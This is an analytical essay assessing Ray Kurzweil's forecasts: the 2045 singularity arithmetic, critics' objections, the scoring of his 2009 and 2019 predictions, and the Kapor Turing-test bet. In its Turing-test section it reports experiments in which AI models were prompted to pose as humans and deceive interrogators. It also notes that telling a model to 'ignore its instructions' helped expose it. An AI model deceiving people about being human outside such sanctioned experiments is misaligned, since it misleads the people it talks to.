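Kurzweil's first book on the subject, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), gave neither the 2029 nor the 2045 date. Its best-known forecast about machine intelligence was that a computer would beat the world chess champion before the century ended. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) introduced the prediction that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) kept that forecast and added a date of 2045 for the Singularity. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) repeats both dates and adds, "So we have kept on schedule for the Singularity."

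Kurzweil has said little new this year. In September the Hungarian news site itmania.hu reported that he stands by both dates, but its article, *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* ("Human intelligence could grow a millionfold by 2045, according to a noted futurist"), drew on the 2024 book. In November, when asked about merging brains with AI for Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he said that machines are "a way of us expanding who we are" and gave no dates.

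| Year | Human-level AI | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | A machine passes the Turing test by 2029 | – |
| 2005 | Computers pass the Turing test "by the end of the 2020s" | 2045, when a year's new computing capacity is a billion times all human intelligence |
| 2024 | Turing test in 2029 | "Around 2045", when people have extended their minds "many millions-fold" |
| 2026 | About 2029, according to itmania.hu | 2045, according to itmania.hu |

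Kurzweil has kept his dates while other people's forecasts have moved from later than his to earlier. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts expected human-level machine intelligence around 2060. By May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus matched his prediction of 2029, and it later moved to as early as 2026, three years before his date.

Kurzweil has changed what he expects in 2045 more than he has changed the date. In the 2005 book, the threshold is machine intelligence a billion times that of all humanity. In the 2024 book, he instead measures how far people extend their own minds, and the factor is in the millions. If everyone's intelligence grew a millionfold, humanity's total would also grow a millionfold, which is a thousandth of the 2005 figure. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but a factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, which would take about 13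 years at the 2024 book's rate for computation per dollar of one doubling every 16 months.

The 2029 forecast is also more demanding than "human-level AI" suggests. Kurzweil argues that a machine able to pass the test would already be far better than the best humans in most fields, and would have to hide this from the judge. If it solved any maths problem instantly, for example, the judge would know it was a machine.

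### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases both dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In the 2024 book, the law is that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. For example, engineers use current computers to design the next generation of chips.

Kurzweil made a stronger claim in a 2001 essay, quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011). He predicted about 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the 2001 rate, and added, "There's even exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth."

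Kurzweil estimated that the whole twentieth century achieved as much as 20 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He expected the next equal amount to take 14 years, and the one after that seven. The historian Michael Bess objects in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* that this reasoning quickly becomes absurd. If each interval were half as long as the last, the intervals from 2000 onward would add up to 28 years (14 ÷ (1 − 0.5)), and progress would become infinite in 2028.

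But intervals of 14 and seven years also roughly fit ordinary exponential growth. If the pace of progress doubles every ten years, equal amounts of progress take about 12.5 years, then 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4. The intervals keep shrinking, but their total grows without limit, so progress never becomes infinite at a finite date. Growth at that rate would produce about 15,000 years of progress over the century, not far from Kurzweil's 20,000. His figures therefore don't require progress to become infinite, as Bess says they do.

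Kurzweil's evidence is the amount of computation a dollar buys, known as price-performance. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only part of this record. The trend in the 2005 book spans five technologies: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each replaced the one before it when the older technology could not be improved much further, and he expected carbon nanotubes to come next. According to the 2024 book, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computation as in 2005. That is 13.5 doublings, which agrees with a doubling time of 16 months.

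### The 2005 argument, step by step

AI Impacts reconstructs the argument from the 2005 book as follows:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 computations per second.
2. The world will spend at least $10^12 a year on computing by 2030. That is a billion lots of $1,000, so each year's new machines will perform at least 10^26 computations per second.
3. All living human brains together also perform about 10^26. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) gives Kurzweil's estimate for one brain as 10^16, and he multiplies it by ten billion people.
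4. Software will arrive in time because scientists will learn how the brain works and copy its methods. Brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year, and databases of brain research were growing about as fast.
5. With both hardware and software in place, computers will pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s.
6. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 computations per second, so each year's new machines will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil calls this point the singularity.

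| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Computations per second for $1,000 | 10^17 | 10^26 |
| Spending on computing in a year | $10^12 | $10^12 |
| Capacity of the year's new machines | 10^26 | 10^35 |
| Capacity of all human brains | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Machines compared with brains | equal | a billion times |

Kurzweil predicts that in the early 2030s, a single year's new machines will match all human brains combined. He says this will not be a singularity, because human intelligence won't have expanded enough by then.

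AI Impacts finds Kurzweil's wait until the 2040s hard to justify, because events in the early 2030s could already be profoundly disruptive. Good's redesign loop could have started by then, but Kurzweil's calculation doesn't include a separate step for AI speeding up AI research.

The choice of a billion is also arbitrary. Letters from Prometheus points out that Kurzweil never explains why the milestone isn't a million or a trillion. The brain estimate is uncertain too. Tyler Emerson, who defended the book in an online discussion, quoted a passage from it that uses 10^19 computations per second for one brain. With that figure, the machines of the mid-2040s would have a million times humanity's capacity, not a billion.

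### The date needs doubling times to shrink

The table relies on the strong, unstated assumption that the computation $1,000 buys will grow a billionfold between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. That is about 30 doublings in 13 years, or one every five months. The top of AI Impacts' range for the early 2030s is 10^29 computations per second a year, or 10^20 per $1,000. Even from that starting point, price-performance would still have to double every eight months.

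With the 16-month doubling time in the 2024 book, 30 doublings take 40 years, so the threshold is reached in the early 2070s. Even from the more generous starting point, it is reached in the late 2050s. Kurzweil's 2045 date therefore depends on his stronger claim from 2001, that the rate of exponential growth itself rises.

Some evidence supported that claim. Letters from Prometheus cites a 2011 study of the world's total computing capacity, which grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold in the next seven years and 130-fold in the seven after that. The doubling time fell from about 16 months to 13 and then 12. If the acceleration had continued, a year's new capacity would reach 10^35 in the mid-2040s, as Kurzweil predicted. But total capacity also grows when people buy more computers, so these figures don't show that prices were falling faster.

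Kurzweil's 2024 book charts the price-performance of computing since 1939 and shows a fairly constant doubling time. The book still gives 2045 as the date of the singularity. Kurzweil originally derived that date from a prediction of how much computation a given sum would buy, but Letters from Prometheus notes that the book no longer makes such a prediction.

### Why benchmarks don't test his theory

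This calculation doesn't use AI benchmark scores, so a score that doubles in a few weeks doesn't test Kurzweil's theory. A better training method could raise the score even if the price of computation stayed the same. *Compare 2029 and 2045 with current trends* covers that price.

Benchmarks can still be evidence about his 2029 forecast. If a machine passes a demanding Turing test by then, the forecast will be right, however the machine was built. But if the machine's success has little to do with the law of accelerating returns, it would be a poor reason to trust his prediction of a singularity in 2045.

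### Allen: the brain gets harder to understand

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed the software step. They argued that neuroscience faces a "complexity brake", meaning that the more closely researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find, so each advance in understanding is harder than the last. If they are right, understanding of the brain may not double every year even if the amount of brain data does.

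AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out why Allen concluded that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045. He argued that it needs software as well as hardware, and that developers could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. He thought understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of scientific progress.

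Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay and did not answer the book's arguments. Kurzweil agreed that hardware was not enough. In the book, he called it "necessary but not sufficient" and said that the software of intelligence matters even more. He and Allen disagreed about how fast people would learn to write that software.

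Developers built today's AI mainly from scratch. A neural network adjusts the strengths of its connections until it gives better answers, and its developers don't need to know how a brain would find them. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil considers this a key advantage because neural networks can solve problems "without understanding them". He adds that they can produce a correct answer without being able to explain it.

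This weakens Allen's conclusion, since slow progress in brain science no longer means slow progress in AI. It also weakens Kurzweil's original case, because he based the software's timing on detailed reverse-engineering of the brain, and the software did not come from that. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil still describes deep learning as re-creating the powers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, but a loose resemblance to the brain is no basis for a timetable. The complexity brake may still apply to AI research, where new ideas also get harder to find.

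### Modis: S-curves and chosen milestones

The physicist Theodore Modis argues that every real case of exponential growth is the early part of an S-curve. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), he places the "knee", the stage at which growth starts to look explosive, no higher than about 13% of the way to the ceiling, because beyond that the S-curve visibly falls behind the exponential. He concludes in his chapter *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that only about a tenfold increase remains after the knee.

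Kurzweil accepts that exponentials level off, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes clear in "The Singularity Is Far", his review of Kurzweil's 2005 book. Kurzweil argues that a new technology starts another S-curve when the last one flattens, and that the final limits are remote. Emerson cites a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that a one-kilogram computer could in theory perform about 10^50 computations per second.

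Modis is right that growth must end, but his method can't show when. If a quantity still appears to be growing exponentially, its ceiling is probably at least eight times the current level (1 ÷ 0.13). It could be a billion times higher, because an exponential curve has no knee to show how far along it we are. By Kurzweil's figures, computation per dollar had grown more than tenfold long ago. Kurzweil makes the same mistake in the other direction when he writes in 2024 that we have entered "the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve", although he had conceded to Kevin Kelly in 2006 that an exponential looks the same everywhere.

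Modis also argues from milestones. Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* explains that he combined 13 lists of turning points in the history of the universe, one of them his own. When he fitted an S-curve to the result, the rate of change peaked around 1990. According to Modis, an exponential would have required more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century.

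Modis later checked his forecasts against 20 years of new data. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he reports seeing none of the milestones that the exponential had predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018. His S-curve puts the next milestone around 2033, possibly as a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

This would be a good test if people agreed on what counts as a milestone. Someone could argue that modern neural networks, which took off in the 2010s, belong on the list, and Modis could reply that they are only part of the cluster due in 2033. Historians often need decades to recognise a turning point, so a list drawn up today will probably miss recent ones. Kurzweil's own milestone chart has the same weakness. One fit to that chart gave a singularity in 2029, while Modis's fit to his own milestones gave a slowdown that began around 1990.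 Hand-picked milestones therefore can't establish whether progress is heading for a singularity or slowing down.

### Quiggin: cheap computing may not transform the economy

The economist John Quiggin accepted the hardware trend but questioned what would follow from it. In *Singularity draft review* (2005), he observed that computing power that doubles every two years grows a thousandfold in 20 years. Computers might then do mostly what they already do, very fast and almost for free, and their contribution to economic growth would shrink towards zero. Alternatively, digital technology could take over one activity after another, and each would begin to improve as fast as computing. This had already happened in communications, where productivity grew at 4% or 5% a year for decades before its growth jumped to about 70% a year around 1990.

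The outcome depends on how much more computation people buy as it gets cheaper, which economists call the elasticity of demand. An elasticity of 1 means that a 1% fall in price raises the amount bought by about 1%, so total spending stays the same. Suppose computing makes up 5% of all spending, its price falls a thousandfold, and spending on everything else stays constant:

| Elasticity of demand | Computation bought | Spending on computing | Share of all spending |
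|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 250 times as much | a quarter as much | 1.3% |
| 1 | 1,000 times as much | the same | 5% |
| 1.2 | 4,000 times as much | four times as much | 17% |

Quiggin calls this a knife-edge, because the economy stays on its familiar path only if the elasticity is very close to 1. In 2005 he thought it was slightly above 1. Nordhaus's economic tests for a singularity, described in *Compare benchmark trends with real work*, rest on similar reasoning.

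Quiggin also suggested why the elasticity might stay close to 1. In weather forecasting, each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying the computing power, so forecasts improve only steadily even as computers get exponentially cheaper. AI looks similar on the Epoch index, which has risen steadily, but not on METR's time horizon, which has grown exponentially.

Quiggin complained that technical progress outside computing had become very slow, and that believers in the singularity dismissed this. As an example, he said his copy of Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to arrive from the United States, as it would have in his great-grandfather's day, though a reader blamed publishing contracts rather than technology. Later figures support his wider point. Letters from Prometheus calculates that American productivity grew by 112% between 1950 and 1984 but by only 73% in the next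 35 years, although computing became vastly cheaper then.

In 2005 he concluded that the singularity was "best considered as science fiction", but he did not rule out unprecedented growth and thought even a small chance of it was worth planning for.

Quiggin republished the review on 19 October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, with a subtitle comparing superhuman AI to fusion power, always 20 years away. He posted it again on 29 November, applying it to the AI boom. The price of running AI models is falling fast and demand is growing, but he asks whether demand will grow enough to produce the revenue that the owners of large data centres expect. AI could take over the economy if superintelligent agents arrive, but if it transforms only a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, most of the money invested in these data centres will be lost. Quiggin's *The singularity and the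 knife-edge* (2026) finds the second outcome slightly more plausible at present, but adds that "no one can tell for sure".

Anthropic's rapid revenue growth doesn't show that the elasticity is well above 1. Its customers were also getting much better models, so we can't tell from their extra spending how they would respond to lower prices alone. Better models could also create demand that cheaper computing would not. Quiggin's framework leaves out this possibility unless better quality counts as a fall in price.

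His argument also doesn't count against Kurzweil's 2029 forecast, because a machine could pass the Turing test by then while most of the economy carried on much as before. It is a stronger objection to the 2045 forecast, because Kurzweil calculates how much computing the world produces and assumes that a profound change in human life will follow.

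## Score the Kurzweil predictions that have fallen due

Kurzweil's 1999 book described life in 2009 and 2019 in enough detail to check. Published scores for the 2009 predictions range from 30% to 94% correct, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the method used.

### How to score old predictions fairly

1. List every dated prediction, or draw a random sample.
2. Before looking up what happened, set a deadline and decide what words such as "common" and "most" mean.
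3. Give the list to several judges who work separately, each in a random order.
4. Let them answer "cannot decide", so that vague predictions don't count as hits.
5. Note how surprising each prediction was when the forecaster made it.

The blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that seemed wrong, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010). Kurzweil objected that the book contained 108. His objection was fair, because seven hand-picked misses don't show how accurate the other 101 were. A random sample avoids this problem but has to be fairly large. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, started with ten random predictions and found five of them true to some extent, which is consistent with an overall rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

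The scorer also has to decide what counts as a prediction. In one chapter of the 1999 book, a fictional woman from the future tells Kurzweil that new drugs have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer. He replies that he wasn't willing to predict that, which IEEE Spectrum calls having it both ways.

The fifth step is the hardest, because almost anything looks obvious afterwards. Kurzweil often gets credit for predicting in 1990 that people would use portable computers to reach international information networks. IEEE Spectrum notes that the French were already using almost three million terminals for online services in 1987. But the newspaper article it cites for that figure also said the same vision had "proved illusory" in the United States. The idea was not new, but predicting that it would catch on was still a real forecast.

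### Kurzweil's own score

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009. He graded 115 of them correct (78%), 12 "essentially correct" (8%), 17 partially correct (12%) and three wrong (2%). The often-quoted 86% combines the first two groups. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a couple of years of the deadline, so by his own account only 78% had fully come true on time.

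In January of that year he had counted 108 predictions in the same book and graded 102 of them (94%) correct or essentially correct. His score fell by eight points when he graded the book again nine months later.

Many of the grades depend on generous readings:

- He marked "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" correct by counting music players, cameras and phones as computers.
- He marked it correct that three-dimensional chips were "commonly used". IEEE Spectrum calls them a niche product at the time.
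- He predicted more than a hundred computers in the average household. The estimate he cites is about 30 per home, and he graded the prediction essentially correct after adding the ones in the car.
- He marked eyeglass displays correct because some existed, arguing that he had never said they would be common.

The grades aren't consistent either. Kurzweil predicted twice in the book that people would create most text by speaking. He graded one version partially correct and the other wrong.

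Several of Kurzweil's correct predictions were about reading aids for blind or dyslexic people that his own companies developed, so they are weak evidence that he can forecast what other people will build.

### Armstrong's volunteers

*Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) describes how Armstrong split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on LessWrong, an online forum, and on Reddit to judge them. Eighteen people signed up and nine took part, each taking the statements in a different random order. The nine gave 531 verdicts in total, with one person judging all 172 statements and another only ten.

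They could count a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. They could not give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt on ambiguous wording, and had to ask whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it. Trivial predictions counted as much as bold ones, so this assessment did not include the fifth step.

In 2020 Armstrong called for volunteers again, in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*. This time 34 people gave 3,078 verdicts on 105 statements.

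| Verdict | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | about 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | about 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | about 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | about 15% |
| False | 32% | just over 50% |

Of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, 42% count as at least weakly true and 46% as at least weakly false. For 2019, Letters from Prometheus gives totals of 24% at least weakly true and 67% at least weakly false.

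A separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia judged the predictions for 2009 more harshly, rating 30% true and 57% false. Its members chose which statements to judge, and most statements had only one judge, so the main panel's result is more reliable.

The judges of the 2019 predictions agreed moderately well. Armstrong scored the verdicts from 1 for true to 5 for false and calculated the standard deviation for each statement, a measure of how far the judges were from their average. It would be 0 if they all agreed and 2 if half said true and half said false. The average standard deviation was 0.97, about one step on the scale. The panel's totals are therefore more dependable than any single judge's verdict.

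### Why the scores differ so much

Even with every "weakly true" counted as a success, Armstrong's first panel gave the 2009 predictions a score of 42%, about half of Kurzweil's 86%. Extra time explains little of this gap, because the panel also allowed two extra years.

How the scorers divided the text matters more. Kurzweil counted 108 predictions, and later 147, in the material that Armstrong split into 172. In one passage, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. He counted this as one prediction and marked it wrong. Armstrong's list split it into two statements, and one judge marked the first false and the second true. Splitting helped Kurzweil here, but it can also hurt him. If three statements depend on a fourth that fails, one mistake counts as four.

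Most of the gap probably comes from different readings of everyday words. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that Kurzweil seems to call a product "common" once it is on sale, whatever its price and however few people own it. Most people would expect to see a common product around them. Armstrong's judges had to read each prediction as someone in 1999 would have, while Kurzweil knew what he had meant and was looking for products that matched.

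The judges could be wrong too. Some may not have known that a product existed by 2011. Another reader suggested showing them Kurzweil's arguments to see how many would change their verdicts. His evidence on computer speeds might well persuade some, but few would probably accept that the average home had a hundred computers.

The volunteers' score is the better guide to how far to rely on a new Kurzweil forecast, because someone reading a new forecast, like the volunteers, has only its wording to judge by.

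### Five predictions in full

| Prediction in Kurzweil's words | Due | His grade | Verdict here |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the defeat of the world chess champion by 1998" | 1998 | Accurate | True |
| "A $1,000 personal computer can perform about a trillion calculations per second" | 2009 | Correct | True |
| "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" | 2009 | Wrong | False |
| Translating telephones are "commonly used for many language pairs" | 2009 | Essentially correct | False in 2009, true roughly ten years later |
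| "By 2010 computers will disappear" | 2010 | None | Cannot decide |

**Chess.** The wording of this prediction is Kurzweil's later summary of a forecast from his 1990 book. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess suited Kurzweil's method because programs played better as processors got faster, and the winner was clear.

**The $1,000 computer.** Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 a $1,000 computer would perform "about a trillion" calculations per second, a price and speed that can be checked. By then a graphics card with a peak speed of 0.9 trillion calculations per second cost about $500, and the rest of the computer cost about the same. Most programs ran far below that peak, but the peak itself was close to the predicted speed.

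Kurzweil predicted **intelligent roads** that would let drivers sit back once the car had locked onto sensors in the highway. He expected them in about ten years, but they still hadn't arrived by 2019. He was right that cars would drive themselves but wrong about how and where, since today's driverless taxis carry their own sensors and started on city streets.

**Translating telephones.** Kurzweil's evidence was a handful of phone apps, including one for Spanish and English released in October 2009. These apps show that the technology existed, but not that people commonly used it for many languages. In 2020, a LessWrong reader thought translation apps had become usable in ordinary conversation only in the previous few years.

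**Disappearing computers.** In a February 2005 talk, Kurzweil predicted that computers would disappear. Taken literally, the prediction is false. If he meant that phones and other small devices would take over much of what computers did, it was already true when he made it, because such devices were popular by 2005, according to IEEE Spectrum. The prediction therefore shows no skill at forecasting on either reading.

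### Patterns by subject and length

Kurzweil's own grades show where he had trouble. In the chapters on computers, education, disabilities, communication and business, he graded 96 predictions and marked 15 of them partially correct or wrong. Seven of the 15 involved speech:

- dictation, which he predicted twice
- conversational interfaces
- students talking to their computers
- synthetic voices that sound fully human
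- live transcripts for deaf people
- intelligent assistants

Two more, teaching software and self-guiding cars, needed machine intelligence. So most of the shortfalls in these chapters were in AI, even by his lenient marking.

Many of these forecasts came true later, so Kurzweil's typical error on AI was to be early. The reader who looked back in 2020 thought he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology, such as carbon nanotube chips, but had done much better on software.

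Kurzweil's least accurate predictions were about virtual reality. The 2019 judges agreed completely on only five statements, and all five were false predictions about virtual presence or touch. One said that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available. The statements they rated most accurate said that a human underclass would persist and that privacy would remain a problem, neither of which required new technology to arrive on time.

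Accuracy was also lower for forecasts that looked further ahead. Excluding "cannot decide", about 48% of the verdicts were favourable for the ten-year forecasts and 26% for the twenty-year ones. The comparison is a little unfair to the longer forecasts, because the second panel judged them against the world as it was in 2019 and allowed no extra years for them to come true.

Kurzweil's forecasts of computing power show the same decline. His forecast of a trillion calculations per second for $1,000 held up after ten years. But Letters from Prometheus reports that on the path in his 2005 book, $1,000 should have bought about 10^16 calculations per second by 2023, and that by his own data it bought about a hundredth of that. That shortfall is 6.6 doublings, or nearly nine years at his later rate of one doubling every 16 months.

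According to Letters from Prometheus, many of the predictions for 2009 that had failed by 2012 had come true by 2020. This claim has weaker support than the panel scores, because the second panel didn't judge those predictions again. If the claim is right, it has two simple explanations. Kurzweil may be about ten years early however far ahead he predicts, in which case most of his predictions for 2019 should be true by 2029. Or progress may take twice as long as he expects, in which case they should be true by 2039.

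How much a delay matters depends on what the forecast is used for. Kurzweil predicted a 20-petaflop supercomputer, one that does 20 million billion calculations per second, by 2009. In 2010 the fastest machine was nearly eight times slower than that, and a critic called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong". IBM's Sequoia reached a peak speed of 20 petaflops in 2012. If speed doubles every year, an eightfold shortfall is the same error as a three-year delay. Three years may not matter to a historian, but Kurzweil himself says that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong.

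### What a score can show

*Assessing Kurzweil* concludes that even a 30% success rate is much better than chance. A reader who asked what the chance rate was was told that this was a subjective impression. Open-ended predictions have no chance rate like the 50% of a coin toss.

A forecaster who always expects fast progress will be right whenever progress is fast. To find out whether he knows more than that, compare him with a simple rule, such as extending each trend at its past rate, and look at the cases where the two disagree. Here is a made-up example with 100 predictions:

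| | Predictions | Forecaster right | Simple rule right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both expect the same | 70 | 36 | 36 |
| Forecaster expects faster progress | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 42 | 60 |

This forecaster scores 42%, the same as Kurzweil did for 2009, but anyone using the rule would have scored higher. Neither of Armstrong's panels compared Kurzweil with such a rule, so he may have done better or worse against one than this forecaster did.

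The 172 predictions also amount to far fewer than 172 independent tests. Faster chips make it more likely that laptops, phones and supercomputers all meet their targets, so those predictions tend to succeed or fail together.

A good record of predicting gadgets is only limited evidence that someone can predict human-level AI. Many of the devices in Kurzweil's 1999 book already existed in some form, and the question was how soon they would become cheap and popular, whereas nobody had a prototype of human-level AI. Expertise doesn't seem to help much in dating its arrival. Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 past predictions of when AI would arrive and could not distinguish experts' predictions from non-experts'.

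The speech and language forecasts are a closer comparison, and they suggest that Kurzweil often predicts the direction of AI correctly but expects advances too soon. That isn't enough to justify adding ten years to his next AI date, because progress in 2026 has been faster than most forecasters expected and a delay measured in the 2000s may no longer apply.

Kurzweil's grading habits also matter for his next deadline, 2029. In a film he made, a machine fails the Turing test that year and passes in 2033. He wrote in his 2010 review that if this happened, he would lose a $20,000 bet but his vision would still be "essentially correct". Anyone who wants to score the 2029 forecast should settle the deadline and the rules of the test before then.

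## Compare 2029 and 2045 with current trends

Kurzweil could correctly predict when something happens but be wrong about its cause or its consequences. His 2029 forecast is easier to check than his 2045 one because he and an opponent agreed on rules for judging it.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor predicted that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil took the other side. Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, staked $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the procedure:

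1. A committee of three picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each side names one member of the committee, and those two choose the third.
2. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text message, for two hours each. That makes 24 hours of interviews. All four candidates may invent their life stories.
3. Each judge then decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine. The computer has to fool at least two judges.
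4. Each judge also ranks the four from least to most human. The computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two foils.

The fourth rule is harder to meet than it looks, because even a computer that the judges could not tell from the people would meet it only somewhat more than half the time. It would be equally likely to come first, second, third or last, and ties count in its favour. But Kurzweil may call for extra sessions before 2029 if he finds the money for them, so a computer that fails once can try again. The rules require at least three trials in a session but do not specify how many the computer has to pass.

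Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, argued that people learn mainly from experience, through their bodies, senses and feelings, and never write down most of what they learn. A computer that learned from scanned books would lack this tacit knowledge, and a smart judge would notice. He also doubted that copying the brain's information processing would be enough, since nobody knew whether that was all the brain did.

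Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor’s “Why I Think I Will Win”*, called the point about book learning Kapor's most compelling argument. He replied that AI could also learn by dealing with people and by watching them online. He also argued that a machine would have to surpass human intelligence to pass, because defending a made-up life story is harder than defending a true one. He was confident in the date because he believed the power of information technology was doubling every year. At that rate, it would grow about 268 million times over the 28 years of the bet, compared with about two million times at the rate in his 2024 book, one doubling every 16 months.

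### Turing tests so far

Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the largest recent experiments, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI at the same time, then chose which was human. The researchers told some of the AIs to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Two smaller experiments used longer games. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran theirs in Finnish, which they expected to be harder for an AI. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, set no time limit and tried to follow Turing's original instructions closely.

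| Where | AI | Length of game | Interrogator took the AI for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | GPT-4.5 with a persona | 5 minutes | 73% of 254 games |
| United States | Llama 3.1 with a persona | 5 minutes | 56% of 247 |
| United States | GPT-4.5 without a persona | 5 minutes | 36% of 141 |
| United States | ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 5 minutes | 23% of 133 |
| United States | GPT-5 with a persona | 15 minutes | 59% of 150 |
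| Finland | GPT-5.2, with a prompt it wrote itself | 30 to 100 minutes | 44% of 36, with 8% undecided |
| New Zealand | GPT-4-Turbo | No limit, about 14 minutes on average | 3% of 37 |

Temtsin and colleagues conclude that it is premature to claim a model has passed the Turing test, and suspect that short time limits explain the earlier successes. Their own data support that suspicion only weakly, because longer games did not make their interrogators significantly more accurate. A likelier explanation for the different results is the age of their model, GPT-4-Turbo, which dates from 2023. Their prompt also told it to answer in formal language of up to two sentences, nearly the opposite of the slangy persona that worked in the United States.

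Turing first described the game with a man pretending to be a woman, and asked whether a machine would fool people as often as the man did. In the New Zealand version of this game, interrogators correctly identified the man and woman 43% of the time, which provides a useful benchmark. In the 15-minute American games, interrogators correctly identified GPT-5 41% of the time. The two figures come from different experiments, but they suggest that a newer model might have met Turing's own standard.

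The Finnish result is weaker than its long games suggest, because judges asked a median of only five questions. With only 36 games, the data are also compatible with judges being able to identify the human almost two-thirds of the time. When judges relied on language, especially colloquial Finnish, they were wrong more often than right.

None of these experiments comes close to the conditions of the bet. In a 15-minute game with two witnesses, the AI gets about seven and a half minutes of the interrogator's time, while the bet gives it two hours with each judge, 16 times as long. The bet's judges could also prepare. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the AI to ignore its instructions, but few tried this. Jones and Bergen recommend tests that last hours and use expert judges.

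In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), the detection program GPTZero identified the AI in 86% to 89% of cases and beat human judges. The bet's judges can't use such a program, because they have to be human, and the bet defines a human as someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, even externally. But the program's success means that AI text still differs from human text, and a trained judge might learn to spot the differences.

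Kurzweil has not claimed victory. When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman was said to have passed the Turing test in 2014, he rejected the result and expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). In an interview in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), he said that this period had begun and that everyone would accept a pass by 2029. Some people will never agree, so the bet's rules are a better way to score him than universal agreement. Under those rules, he now looks more likely to win than Kapor. An undated snapshot of Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) put his chances at 85%.

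### Stricter meanings of human-level AI

In the same interview, Kurzweil said that human-level AI, or AGI, is "actually the same prediction" as passing the Turing test. He defines AGI as a system that can do what an expert in every field can do, all at the same time. These seem to be two predictions, because in the experiments GPT-4.5 fooled most of its interrogators without being an expert in every field. The interrogators mostly made small talk, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems, which is no longer the same as how intelligent it is.

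Other people have proposed harder tests. In 2022 Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet on AGI, and supporters raised the stakes to $500,000. One of the tasks in Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) is to turn arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check. Another test, the Total Turing Test, gives the machine a robot body.

| Meaning of human-level AI | Late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Passes for a person in a short text chat | Met | GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1, each with a persona |
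| Passes the test in the Kapor bet | Unknown | The experiments so far were much shorter or easier |
| Can do what experts in every field can do | Not met | No model met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task in November |
| Can formalise any published proof | Disputed | OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a computer-checked proof, but "any" asks for much more |
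| Passes for a person in a robot body | Not met | Temtsin and colleagues know of no technology that could |
| Thinks | Disputed | People disagree about whether passing a Turing test would show this |

Experiments may never settle the last row. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) distinguishes people who think language models have passed the Turing test and show signs of thought, people who accept that the models passed but deny that they are intelligent, and people who deny that they passed. A better model might persuade the third group that models can pass the test without changing the views of the other two.

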